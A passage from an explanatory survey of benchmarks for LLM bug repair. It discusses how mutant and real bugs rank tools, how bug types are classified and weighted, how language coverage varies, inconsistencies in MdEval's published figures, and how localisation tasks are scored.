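AlphaRepair came first on both the real bugs and the mutants, and the rank correlation between the two across all 12 tools is about 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. However, SelfAPR, which had trained on bugs much like the mutants, rose from fifth place on the real bugs to second on the mutants. TBar, which had no templates for some of the operators that the mutations changed, fell from fourth to eighth.

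The result also depended on which mutations the researchers chose. PraPR fixed 76 of 100 bugs in bitwise operators, while AlphaRepair fixed 5. When the mutation simplified a condition, AlphaRepair fixed 57 of 100 bugs and PraPR fixed none. A different mix of mutations could therefore have reversed the tools' ranking. Ouyang and colleagues consider mutants promising for large evaluations, but warn that these simple ones may not represent real bugs.

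In Mahmud's results, the rank correlation between the 12 models' accuracy with accidental bugs and with mutants is about 0.95 across the 42 matched designs. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of bug are alike, because half the modules in each test were the same correct ones, and wrongly rejecting those was by far the most common mistake. The two rankings would have been similar almost regardless of the bugs. The models missed too few bugs for a ranking by misses alone to mean much.

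In the results from *SWE-at-Scale*, GPT-5.4-mini comes last on every set, but the order of the other three models changes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next leads on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash leads by 16 percentage points on the LM Modify bugs in the table. Only SWE-at-Scale+ gives the same order as Verified.

That doesn't prove that benchmarks with inserted bugs rank models wrongly. The top three scores on Verified are all above 90%, so small differences decide their order. GLM-5.3-Flash comes first on DeepSWE, a set of new tasks written by people, so the two human-made benchmarks also rank models differently. A fair test would need many models and natural bugs that none of them had seen in training.

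Which model inserts the bugs may also affect the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 56% of the bugs it had made by LM Modify, but 36% and 40% of those made the same way by two other models. The other three models resolved GPT-5.4-mini's bugs at only slightly higher rates than those two models' bugs, if at all. With LM Rewrite, GPT-5.4-mini had no clear advantage on its own bugs, so the effect may be limited to bugs that a model inserts on purpose, as GPT-4 did for DebugBench.

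## How errors are classified

A benchmark's total score can hide large differences between kinds of bug, so many builders sort their bugs into types and report a score for each. But their criteria differ, so the same bug can fall under very different headings.

### Four ways to sort a bug

The faulty version of `largest` has an extra `- 1` on line 3. Suppose that another programmer got line 3 right but ended the function with `return Best`, with a capital letter. The two bugs would fall under these headings:

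| What the builders sort by | Example | The extra `- 1` | `return Best` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake in the code | DebugBench, MdEval | Operation error | Undefined object |
| The judge's verdict | xCodeEval | Wrong answer | Runtime error |
| The compiler's message | DeepFix | None, as the code is valid | Undeclared variable, if the program were in C |
| The shape of the fix | Studies of Defects4J | One line | One line |

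Verdicts and compiler messages are rarely ambiguous, but they describe only symptoms. Bugs can also be classified by the kind of edit that fixes them, which a script can identify from the reference fix. *ASAD* (2026), a paper on debugging agents, reports that Codeflaws assigns each bug to one of 39 classes based on the difference between the faulty and corrected code.

Sorting bugs by the type of mistake is the most informative method, but someone has to decide what the mistake was. Tian and colleagues count a missing or added 1 as an operation error, which they define as an error in arithmetic or other operations. In `largest`, the extra `- 1` also makes a loop stop too early and skip a position in a list, so the bug could reasonably be called a "condition error" or "faulty indexing" instead.

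One of their own examples, a C++ program with two bugs, has the same problem. They label the bugs "indexing error" and "operation error", but either label would fit either bug. One bug makes a loop run a step too far. The other subtracts the letter z instead of the letter a when the program converts a letter into a position in a table.

### DebugBench's 18 types

Tian and colleagues based their scheme on *Find the Bug*, a 2004 book of incorrect programs by Adam Barr. It has four categories (syntax, reference, logic and multiple errors) and 18 minor types. The table shows the results they published in 2024 for a June 2023 version of GPT-4. It also shows how many bugs of each type human programmers fixed, out of 12.

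| Category | Type | Bugs | GPT-4 | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `=` and `==` confused | 137 | 87.9% | 11 |
| | Missing colon | 129 | 93.6% | 12 |
| | Unclosed parenthesis | 133 | 89.6% | 12 |
| | Wrong separator, such as a comma | 68 | 89.0% | 12 |
| | Wrong indentation | 45 | 87.8% | 12 |
| | Unclosed string | 125 | 91.4% | 12 |
| | Malformed comment | 124 | 78.0% | 11 |
| Reference | Faulty indexing | 206 | 77.1% | 10 |
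| | Undefined object | 187 | 81.7% | 12 |
| | Undefined method | 167 | 78.5% | 11 |
| | Misused keyword | 124 | 83.6% | 11 |
| Logic | Condition error | 260 | 73.1% | 10 |
| | Operation error | 180 | 68.6% | 10 |
| | Variable error | 100 | 63.1% | 9 |
| | Other error | 50 | 72.2% | 10 |
| Multiple | Two bugs | 750 | 70.7% | 11 |
| | Three bugs | 750 | 58.9% | 9 |
| | Four bugs | 718 | 55.9% | 8 |

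The last three types are defined only by the number of bugs, so a program with a missing colon and an unclosed string goes under "two bugs" along with programs that have two subtle logic errors. Tian and colleagues made so many of these programs to get enough examples of each combination, but their published results separate them only by number of bugs.

GPT-4 repaired 80.1% of the programs with one bug, and its success rate fell as the number of bugs rose. If each bug in a merged program were an independent problem of average difficulty, GPT-4 would have repaired 64% of programs with two bugs, 51% with three and 41% with four. It did better than that in all three cases, perhaps because a model that can identify what a program is for can correct all the bugs at once.

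Tian and colleagues report overall repair rates of 75.0% for GPT-4 and 62.1% for GPT-3.5. Three programmers, each with more than four years' experience, repaired 193 of 216 bugs, or 89.4%. They were given the same number of bugs of each type, so the fairest comparison is with the unweighted average of GPT-4's rates for the 18 types, which is 77.8%. The programmers also had the advantage of being able to run the code and pause it at any line, and they spent about 20 minutes on each bug, whereas GPT-4 answered within ten seconds without running anything.

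The human results for individual error types are too uncertain to be very useful. The programmers fixed 9 of 12 variable errors, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

### Longer and shorter lists

Liu and colleagues drew up 47 error types for MdEval. Many apply to any language, but others exist in only one, such as the missing `mut` in Rust. Another is the misused macro in C. A macro is a rule for replacing text before the program compiles, and it can go wrong like this:

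```c
#define SQUARE(x) x * x
```

The compiler turns `SQUARE(1 + 2)` into `1 + 2 * 1 + 2`, which equals 5 instead of 9 because multiplication comes first. The fix is to put parentheses around each `x` and around the whole product. A third language-specific type is the unused variable in Go. The Go compiler rejects any program that contains one, while in Python it is harmless.

A long list of error types captures such details but leaves few bugs in each type. MdEval has about 28 repair items per type, spread over its 20 languages, so a score for one type in one language would depend on a handful of programs. The mix of types also varies between languages, because Liu and colleagues balanced the difficulty levels instead. A model may therefore do worse in one language than in another because the types of error there are harder.

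The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) has only five types, taken from a general scheme called Orthogonal Defect Classification:

- assignment;
- checking;
- algorithm;
- build, package and merge;
- timing and serialization.

These categories make sense in any programming language, so adding a language to a benchmark only requires new examples for each. They are also broad, and "algorithm" could cover most errors in a contest program.

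Another approach is to collect the bugs first and derive the types from them. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, starts from 5,416 bugs. People had fixed 2,444 of them and GPT-5.4 had found 3,205, with 233 in both groups. Language models sorted the bugs into categories and merged most of the small categories, which left 33. The researchers used both groups because categories drawn from only one might have fitted the other badly.

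### What a compiler would catch anyway

Syntax errors make up 761 of DebugBench's 4,253 items, or 18%, and more than a third of the programs with a single bug. A compiler, or Python's parser, finds nearly all of them in a fraction of a second and usually points to the right line. The main exception is `=` in place of `==`, which C++ often accepts.

The true share of bugs that a compiler would catch is larger, because Java and C++ compilers also reject undefined objects and methods, which Tian and colleagues count as reference errors. If the bug types are spread evenly over the three languages, about half of the single-bug programs would not start running. Many of the merged programs presumably contain such an error too.

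A programmer's editor has probably already flagged an error like a missing colon, so scores on such items are weak evidence of how much a model would help. This is a good reason to leave them out, as Prenner and Robbes did in RunBugRun.

Tian and colleagues also gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the error messages from LeetCode. Both models then repaired more syntax and reference errors but fewer logic errors. The message "'(' was never closed" points almost directly to the fix. In another program, a function that should have called itself with n − 1 used n + 1 instead, so it never stopped. LeetCode reported only that the program had run out of stack memory, and the researchers suggest that such details can distract a model.

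### How the mix of types sets the average

A score on DebugBench depends on its mix of error types, much as a score on SWE-Bench Pro depends on its mix of bug fixes and feature requests. The model determines the success rate for each type, but the builders determine how much each type counts. From the table above, GPT-4 repaired 88.2% of syntax errors, 79.9% of reference errors, 70.0% of logic errors and 61.9% of programs with multiple errors. The plain average of these four rates is 75.0%, the same as the published score. But the categories differ greatly in size. If every bug counts equally, the result is

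(761 × 88.2 + 684 × 79.9 + 590 × 70.0 + 2,218 × 61.9) / 4,253 ≈ 70.6%.

Other choices move the score further:

| What counts | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The four categories equally, as in the published scores | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Every bug equally | 70.6% | 57.0% |
| The 18 types equally | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| Only programs with one bug | 80.1% | 68.0% |
| Only programs with one bug, without syntax errors | 75.3% | 62.8% |
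| Only logic errors | 70.0% | 54.9% |
| Only programs with several bugs | 61.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-4's overall score could therefore range from 62% to 80% across these mixes, even if its success rate on each type of bug stayed the same. The gap between the two models is steadier, at 12 to 15 percentage points, because GPT-4 did better on every type. When two models are good at different types of bugs, as some of the older repair tools were, the mix can also affect which one scores higher.

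Comparing scores that researchers averaged differently can be misleading too. Majdoub and Ben Charrada (2024), in *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models*, tested five open models on DebugBench and counted every bug equally. They compared the results with the published 62.1% for GPT-3.5 and concluded that only DeepSeek-Coder, at 66.6%, had beaten it. But GPT-3.5 scores 57.0% when every bug counts equally, so Llama 3 70B, at 58.6%, was roughly level with it. (Some of their scores moved by two or three points when they repeated a test, so a gap of 1.6 points means little.)

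Benchmark builders who collect a model's mistakes also get that model's mix of error types, which they may not have chosen deliberately. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), GPT-4o sorted bugs from several sources into five broad types. Bugs that people had inserted were more often logic errors. One model's mistakes tended to involve special cases and constraints, while a smaller model's tended to involve data types and misused library functions.

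### Which types are still hard

Newer models no longer have GPT-4's difficulties with unclosed strings. The small models from late 2026 that Farrag tested missed under 1% of the faulty short programs, which leaves little room for differences between error types. More recent results by error type mostly come from whole projects, where researchers use other categories.

*RepoDebug* (2025) keeps DebugBench's four categories but places the bugs in whole projects. Syntax errors were again the easiest and multiple errors the hardest for the models tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

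In *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026), a benchmark of mobile network software, every model did best on null-pointer bugs, where the code tries to use a value that isn't there. Adding one check often fixes these. Concurrency bugs, such as race conditions, were the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the highest average resolution rate, 30.0%, but resolved only 17.6% of the concurrency bugs.

The agents in *Active-SWE* have to find bugs without an issue to guide them. They did better on exception safety bugs, where a program mishandles a failed operation, than on state and lifecycle bugs, which involve data that changes over time and objects that a program creates and discards. State and lifecycle bugs may be harder because the faulty line can look fine by itself, and the error appears only when one follows what happened earlier in the run.

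Estimates of how long a programmer would need for a fix separate easy tasks from hard ones more clearly. *BenchChecker* (2026) breaks down the SWE-bench Verified results by these estimates. OpenHands, an agent running GPT-5, resolved 85% of the 194 tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 69% of the 261 tasks at 15 minutes to an hour, and 33% of the 42 tasks at one to four hours. Only three tasks have longer estimates, and it resolved one of them.

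### Fixes in one place and in several

Repair researchers often sort bugs by whether the reference fix changes a single line, a single hunk (a block of consecutive changed lines) or multiple hunks. In *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found that 372 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J have multi-hunk fixes.

Even this count depends on the definition. Nashid and colleagues' figures imply 463 single-hunk bugs in Defects4J, but *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) classifies only 276 as single-hunk in a slightly larger version. The lower count appears to include only fixes within one function. Nashid and colleagues also relied on the markers in the patch files, and Git normally puts changes that are only a few lines apart under one marker.

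A bug in Mockito, a Java library that creates stand-in objects for tests, shows why such repairs can be hard. When a user asked for an object with extra features and also asked that a program be able to save it to a file, the second request overwrote the first. The fix records the second request in one source file and acts on it in another. Neither change works without the other, so a model can't test them one at a time.

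Campos and colleagues gave six models the faulty function and the failing tests for 400 bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. In one attempt, the models repaired an average of 45.1% of single-line bugs, 34.4% of other single-hunk bugs and 27.5% of multi-hunk bugs. The fix for each bug stays within a single function, so the test leaves out bugs with the most scattered fixes.

Bugs are harder to repair when their hunks are more widely spread. Nashid and colleagues gave models the exact locations of the 372 multi-hunk bugs, and the best model, o4-mini, repaired 26.9% with a single prompt. More than half of its patches didn't compile. When o4-mini was also given similar past fixes as examples and feedback from failed attempts, it repaired 64.4% of the bugs whose hunks all lay in one function, 33.5% of those spread over several functions in one file, and only three of the 11 most scattered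 bugs (27.3%).

*Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all 835 bugs. Its system is given the faulty functions and repairs one hunk at a time. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it correctly fixed 335 of the 483 bugs confined to one function (69%) and 85 of the other 352 (24%), or 50% overall. Some earlier studies left out those 352 bugs, and RepairBench has a similar restriction. Leaving them out here would have raised the reported rate to 69%.

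Coding agents have since made much of this difficulty disappear. Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four agents on the same 372 Java bugs and 32 Python ones, in runs that continued until May 2026:

| Agent | Model | Repairs that passed all tests | Changed every file in the reference fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | 66.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 87.4% | 75.3% |
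| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | 40.4% |

The success rates still fell as the fixes became more scattered. The agents could run the tests as they worked, which o4-mini could not do with a single prompt, and they may have seen some of the old Java fixes in training. These advantages may account for part of the improvement.

The last column also shows a problem with sorting bugs by the shape of the fix. Claude Code repaired 375 bugs but changed all of the reference files in only 267 cases, so at least 108 of its repairs left one or more of those files unchanged. Some of these patches may be wrong in ways that the tests missed. But others are probably valid fixes made elsewhere, and a bug that a developer fixed by changing three files may need changes to only one.

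## Which programming languages are covered

Most older bug-fixing benchmarks use a single language, usually Java, Python or C. As of 2024, less common languages such as Rust, Go and Ruby made up only 13% of research on repair with language models, according to a study cited in *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (Luo, Klein and colleagues, 2025).

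Newer benchmarks cover more languages. DebugBench and DebugEval have bugs in C++, Java and Python, the repair part of xCodeEval covers 11 languages, and MdEval covers 20. Multi-SWE-bench applies the SWE-bench design to seven languages other than Python. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) lists two similar extensions: SWE-PolyBench, for Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, and SWE-Sharp, for C#. OdinEval has bugs in Odin, a less mainstream language.

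A few benchmarks cover hardware. Engineers can simulate a circuit, so a benchmark can run tests on it much as it would on a program. RTLReviewBench uses single Verilog modules. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 417 bugs from six open-source chip projects written in Verilog, its extension SystemVerilog, and Chisel, a newer language built on Scala. *VeriBugBench* (2026) describes Verilog bugs made by reversing common types of repair. For example, if engineers often add a missing condition to fix a bug, a script can remove such a condition from working code.

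| Benchmark | Languages | Same bugs in each language? |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Java, Python | Yes |
| HumanEvalFix | C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust | Yes |
| DebugBench | C++, Java, Python | No |
| xCodeEval, repair part | C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | No |
| MdEval | C, C++, C#, Common Lisp, F#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, JSON, Julia, Markdown, Pascal, PHP, Python, R, Ruby, Rust, Scala, Swift | No |
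| Multi-SWE-bench | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Rust, TypeScript | No |
| HWE-Bench | Verilog, SystemVerilog, Chisel | No |

A benchmark that covers many languages can have far more bugs in some than in others. Luo and colleagues used a smaller version of xCodeEval with 5,068 bugs, of which 739 are in C# and 183 in JavaScript. If every bug counts equally, C# affects the score about four times as much as JavaScript.

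### The same bug in several languages

In a parallel benchmark, the builders carry each bug over into several languages. This is easy for the extra `- 1` in `largest`. The faulty line would look like this in Java:

```java
for (int i = 1; i < numbers.length - 1; i++) {
```

The Python and Java versions fail on the same lists for the same reason, so if a model repairs bugs like this more often in Python, the cause must be the language or the way the benchmark runs the code.

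Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, made this kind of comparison with 297 of the student bugs in IntroClass. They used the original C programs and a Java translation that keeps the same structure. They also tested the models on two unrelated sets, 483 Java bugs from Defects4J and 106 bugs from BugsCpp, a collection from C and C++ projects. The table shows the share of bugs that four open models from 2023 and 2024 repaired correctly, with up to 30 attempts at each student bug and 200 at each project bug:

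| Model | Student bugs, C | Same bugs, Java | Project bugs, C and C++ | Other project bugs, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 45.5% | 42.1% | 5.7% | 19.5% |
| StarCoder | 24.2% | 22.9% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 19.9% | 17.2% | 4.7% | 15.3% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

Every model did slightly better in C on the student bugs, but far better in Java on the project bugs. Sun and colleagues attribute the low BugsCpp scores to the models' limited ability to generalise across languages, but the results on the student bugs don't support that. The length of the code is probably a better explanation. One BugsCpp bug closely resembles a bug in Defects4J, but it spans 166 lines instead of 51, and none of the four models could fix it.

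The drawback of a parallel benchmark is that many bugs exist in only some languages. Forgetting `mut` is only possible in Rust. A product too large for Java's `int` type doesn't overflow in Python, where whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows. When Luo and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V3 translate faulty contest programs into other languages, about 36% of 32,277 test results changed category, for example from a compilation error to a pass. In one case, a C program with a missing semicolon worked once translated into Python, which doesn't need semicolons. The model may also have repaired some bugs by accident while translating.

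A parallel benchmark therefore tests mistakes that its languages have in common, but not knowledge specific to one of them. This gap matters because Liu and colleagues found that models did worst on MdEval's language-specific errors.

### Different bugs in each language

In a native benchmark, each language has its own bugs. These can be more typical of the language, but a difference in scores between languages may come from the bugs rather than the languages. According to *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), issues from Java and Rust projects tend to be longer, while fixes in JavaScript and TypeScript tend to be more localised, often with fewer than three hunks. A model could score higher in JavaScript because the fixes are smaller.

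Comparing repair rates across languages can be misleading when each language has its own set of bugs, as results for Rust show. Luo and colleagues measured how often at least one of ten attempts by DeepSeek-V3 repaired a bug in xCodeEval. The rate was 89.9% in PHP, 89.0% in Python and only 65.6% in Rust. They attribute the lower rate in Rust mainly to the smaller amount of Rust code available for training. But in MdEval the same model repaired 82.9% of the Rust bugs with a single attempt each, slightly more than the 81.2% it repaired in PHP. The model's knowledge of Rust can't explain both results, so the Rust bugs in xCodeEval are evidently much harder, perhaps because people who enter contests in Rust attempt harder problems.

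When a model can't fix a bug, a system built by Luo and colleagues translates the code into another language, repairs it there and translates the result back. This raised the Rust score by 22 percentage points. An older method, which retries in Rust using feedback from failed tests, raised it by 18 points. The model could therefore have made most of the missing repairs in Rust, given more attempts.

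A compromise between the two designs is to use the same problems in every language, with bugs made by different people. Sun and colleagues did this with 563 AtCoder problems from ConDefects, and each model's scores in Java and Python differed by about one percentage point or less. The repair part of DebugEval also uses a single set of AtCoder problems for its three languages. *COAST* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced DebugEval, reports that GPT-4o-mini repaired 65.2% of the Python bugs, 67.2% of the C++ bugs and 67.4% of the Java bugs. The much smaller DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B repaired 31.9%, 43.5% and 46.4% respectively. Differences between common languages may therefore shrink as models improve.

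#### When the prompt changes the ranking

Campos and colleagues tested 13 models on native bugs from Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python projects. When the models received only the faulty function, a different one came first in each language:

| Language | Best model | Repaired in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| PHP | DeepSeek R1, distilled version | 18.4% |
| JavaScript | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.5% |
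| Python | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% |

Campos and colleagues conclude that different models suit different languages, but they also found that the Python scores were low largely because the models indented their code wrongly. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together, so a good repair with the wrong number of spaces can fail to run. Gemini 2.0 Flash made far fewer of these errors, which helps explain why it came first. Running an automatic formatter on the models' code might have changed the ranking.

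The researchers then gave six of the models the failing tests as well as the function, using 100 bugs in each language. OpenAI's o3-mini now came first in Java, JavaScript and PHP. Python had been the weakest language for five of the six models when they were given only the function, but with the tests it became the strongest for three of them. These results make it hard to tell which language is hardest for models or which model is best at Python.

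Some evidence suggests that repair skills carry over to new languages. In *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair*, Wang (2025) tested the repair of security flaws in seven languages. After extra training on the task, GPT-4o outperformed earlier methods in a language left out of that training.

### MdEval's scores by language

Liu and colleagues tested 40 models on MdEval, the newest of them from late 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini did best at repair, scoring 72.9% overall. The table compares it with three other models in some of the 20 languages. The percentages matter less than the pattern, since current models would surely score much higher.

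| Language | o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | GPT-4o | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 72.9% | 70.3% | 67.5% | 28.6% |
| Rust | 98.6% | 88.6% | 84.3% | 38.6% |
| Java | 91.7% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 18.3% |
| Python | 90.2% | 82.0% | 91.8% | 49.2% |
| C | 65.7% | 81.4% | 14.3% | 70.0% |
| Swift | 60.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 25.0% |
| JSON | 42.4% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 25.4% |
| Markdown | 25.0% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
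| HTML | 5.2% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |

The C scores vary more than chance can explain. Each language has only about 60 to 80 repair items, so chance alone could move a score by ten percentage points. But GPT-4o repaired 10 of the 70 C programs, while CodeLlama 34B, a much weaker model, repaired 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's C score rose from 34.3% to 81.4% between its June and October versions, although its overall score rose by only four points.

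GPT-4o's low score in C is more likely due to the form of its answers than to poor knowledge of the language. For example, if a model returns only the corrected function and the test program expects a complete file, a good repair won't compile. Wrong indentation in Python had a similar effect. An unusually low score in one language is a reason to inspect some of the failed repairs before drawing conclusions about the model.

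### Bugs in JSON, Markdown and HTML

Three of MdEval's 20 languages aren't programming languages in the usual sense. JSON is a format for storing data, Markdown is a way to mark headings and emphasis in plain text, and HTML describes the content of web pages. A document in one of these formats normally takes no input and computes no output, so the definition of a faulty program as one that returns the wrong output for some input doesn't fit. A "bug" has to mean something else:

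- **JSON.** The text can break the rules of the format. For example, `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36,}` has a comma too many, and a strict parser rejects it. The text can also be valid but contain the wrong kind of value, such as a word where some program expects a number.
- **HTML.** Browsers try to display almost anything. If the author forgets to close a bold section, the page still appears, with too much of it in bold.
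- **Markdown.** Nearly any text is valid, so a bug is a difference between what the author wanted and what appears. Many programs treat `#Results` as ordinary text because a heading needs a space after the `#`.

All the models did badly on HTML, where the highest score was 22.4%. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model that repaired only 20.6% of all items, scored 13.8% on HTML, compared with 5.2% for o1-mini. Yet o1-mini could usually find the HTML bugs, choosing the faulty piece of code from four options 69.0% of the time, about the same as its average across all languages. Some good repairs may therefore be failing the tests. Two HTML pages can look identical in a browser but have different source code, so a test that compares the source code would fail one of them.

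These three formats pull down the overall score. The percentages imply that o1-mini repaired 951 of 1,305 items overall, but only 43 of the 177 in JSON, Markdown and HTML. Without them, its score would be

(951 − 43) / (1,305 − 177) ≈ 80.5%.

The formats make up 14% of the items but account for 38% of o1-mini's failures. Excluding them would hardly change the comparison between leading models, because the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would also rise by about seven points. But a measure of how well a model repairs programs should exclude them.

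### Hardware projects

The best recent evidence on language in whole projects comes from HWE-Bench. Cui and colleagues gave seven models a bug report and the complete project, and let them run commands and simulations. GPT-5.4, running in Codex, did best in April 2026 and resolved 70.7% of the tasks:

| Project | Language | Bugs | Resolved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | Verilog and SystemVerilog | 35 | 97.1% |
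| Caliptra | Verilog and SystemVerilog | 16 | 93.8% |
| Ibex | Verilog and SystemVerilog | 35 | 91.4% |
| XiangShan | Chisel | 54 | 68.5% |
| OpenTitan | Verilog and SystemVerilog | 245 | 64.1% |
| Rocket Chip | Chisel | 32 | 62.5% |

Overall, GPT-5.4 resolved 71.9% of the Verilog and SystemVerilog bugs and 66.3% of the Chisel bugs. The gap between CVA6 and OpenTitan, which use the same languages, is much larger, at 33 points. Cui and colleagues conclude that the language matters less than the project. This seems right, although two Chisel projects are limited evidence.

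Project size doesn't explain the scores either. Rocket Chip has 47,000 lines of code and OpenTitan has 1.5 million, but they were about equally hard. More than 40% of Rocket Chip's bugs involve configuration or the connections between modules, and the symptom often appears in a different module from the fault. If a benchmark has only one project per language, readers could easily mistake a difference like this for an effect of the language.

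Public collections of code contain 100 to 1,000 times fewer Verilog and SystemVerilog files than Python files, so the scores above 90% show that models can do well in a language with relatively little training data. But scores varied more between models than they did in Python. Cui and colleagues report scores of 47.7% to 70.7% on HWE-Bench, against 73% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. The weaker models may have less general skill to apply in an unfamiliar field. The Python scores may also be closer together because all the models had seen the fixes in training.

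### Errors in published comparison tables

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table comparing it with earlier ones, and later authors often copy the numbers. These tables need checking. In the MdEval paper's table, the column headed "Size (Easy/Middle/Hard)" lists 1,438, 1,401 and 1,414 for DebugBench. Those are its counts for C++, Java and Python, so a reader would wrongly conclude that DebugBench has an even mix of easy, medium and hard bugs. The rows for DebugEval and CodeEditorBench, which also cover three languages, probably have the same problem. FixEval's row has two numbers instead of three, presumably because it covers two languages.

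The figures for MdEval's own size are also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues write that it has 3,897 items, but the numbers in its row of the comparison table add up to 3,513, and the difficulty counts in a second table add up to 3,915. The number of tests is 6,838 in the text and 7,133 in the second table.

Liu and colleagues apparently tested o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on slightly different versions of MdEval, which would explain two of the three totals. In C#, o1-mini's repair score of 76.1% matches 51 correct repairs out of 67, while Claude's 57.8% matches 37 out of 64 but no whole number out of 67. The same calculation for all 20 languages gives 1,305 repair items for o1-mini and 1,299 for Claude, because o1-mini's version apparently had three more C# bugs and three more C++ bugs. MdEval has three tasks, so the totals would be 3,915 and 3,897. The difference has a tiny effect on the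 scores. The remaining total, 3,513, matches the apparent earlier version with 18 languages, so that row was probably never updated.

The MdEval table also omits xCodeEval, which had already covered repair in 11 languages. Yang and colleagues include xCodeEval in their table but list six error types for it, apparently because they counted the verdict for a passing program as an error type.

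## Identifying and locating a bug

A model that fails to repair a bug may have failed to find it, or may have found it and written a bad fix. A repair score does not distinguish these cases, so some benchmarks also test three smaller tasks: recognition (telling a faulty program from a correct one), identification (naming the type of bug) and localisation (saying which line, function or file contains it).

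These tasks have short answers, which are easy to score but also easier to guess. How much a model can gain by guessing depends on the format.

### Formats, measures and guessing

| Task | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Say whether a single program is faulty | 50%, if half the programs are faulty |
| Recognition | Choose the faulty one of two programs | 50% |
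| Recognition | The same, but it must be right in both orders | 25% |
| Identification | Choose from 4 error types | 25% |
| Identification | Choose from 47 error types | 2.1% |
| Localisation | Choose from 4 lines or snippets | 25% |
| Localisation | Name the faulty line of the six-line `largest` | 16.7% |
| Localisation | List every faulty line of `largest` and no others | 1.6%, for a random set of lines |

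The usual measure for multiple-choice questions is accuracy, the share of right answers. Localisation without fixed options needs other measures, because a model may list several lines or rank them by how suspicious they look. For example, a model might rank line 4 of `largest` first and line 3 second, and list no other lines, when only line 3 is faulty.

- **Top-N accuracy** counts a success if a faulty line is among the first N suspects. The model fails at top-1 but succeeds at top-3.
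- **Exact match** requires the list to contain every faulty line and nothing else, so the model fails.
- **Precision** is the share of listed lines that are faulty (1/2), and **recall** is the share of faulty lines that the model listed (1/1). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 2/3.

High top-N accuracy can be easy to reach when programs are short. Ten lines chosen at random from a 20-line program would include the faulty one half the time. *FLARE* (2026) reports results for 100 faulty solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest exercises. A model with a simple prompt ranked the faulty line first in 51% of them and among its top ten in 79%.

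In a whole project, a guess is very unlikely to find the bug, and N can be chosen to suit how the results will be used. *RGFL* (2026) checks whether the right file is among the top three because its repair system passes only three files to the next stage.

### DebugEval's four tasks

DebugEval tests recognition, identification, localisation and repair in Python, C++ and Java. Yang and colleagues built the tasks from different material:

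- **Localisation.** They took up to 20 programs for each of DebugBench's 15 single-bug error types in each language. The model chooses from four lines. The right one is the line that differs from the correct program, and the others are random lines from the same program. Bugs whose fix adds or deletes a line are left out, since they don't fit this format.
- **Identification.** The programs also come from DebugBench, with equal numbers of syntax, reference, logic and multiple errors. The model chooses one of these four categories.
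- **Repair.** The bugs come from users' submissions to 138 AtCoder problems published between September 2023 and April 2024.
- **Recognition.** For each language there are 800 pairs of programs from DebugBench and LiveCodeBench, and the two programs in a pair differ by only a few lines. The model sees each pair in both orders and must choose the faulty program both times.

The benchmark has 5,712 items. The published percentages imply that 578 of them test localisation and 2,320 test identification, along with 414 for repair and 2,400 for recognition. These are some of the results from 2024:

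| Model | Localisation | Identification | Repair | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 87.2% | 59.4% | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 50.2% | 66.6% | 89.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.9% | 34.3% | 57.2% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6% | 36.6% | 29.6% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 27.5% | 26.2% | 40.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.2% | 25.9% | 11.9% | 1.6% |

GPT-4o-mini appears to be much better at locating bugs than at repairing them, but some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its score s is then

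s = k + (1 − k) × c, so k = (s − c) / (1 − c).

For GPT-4o-mini's localisation score, this gives

k = (0.824 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.765.

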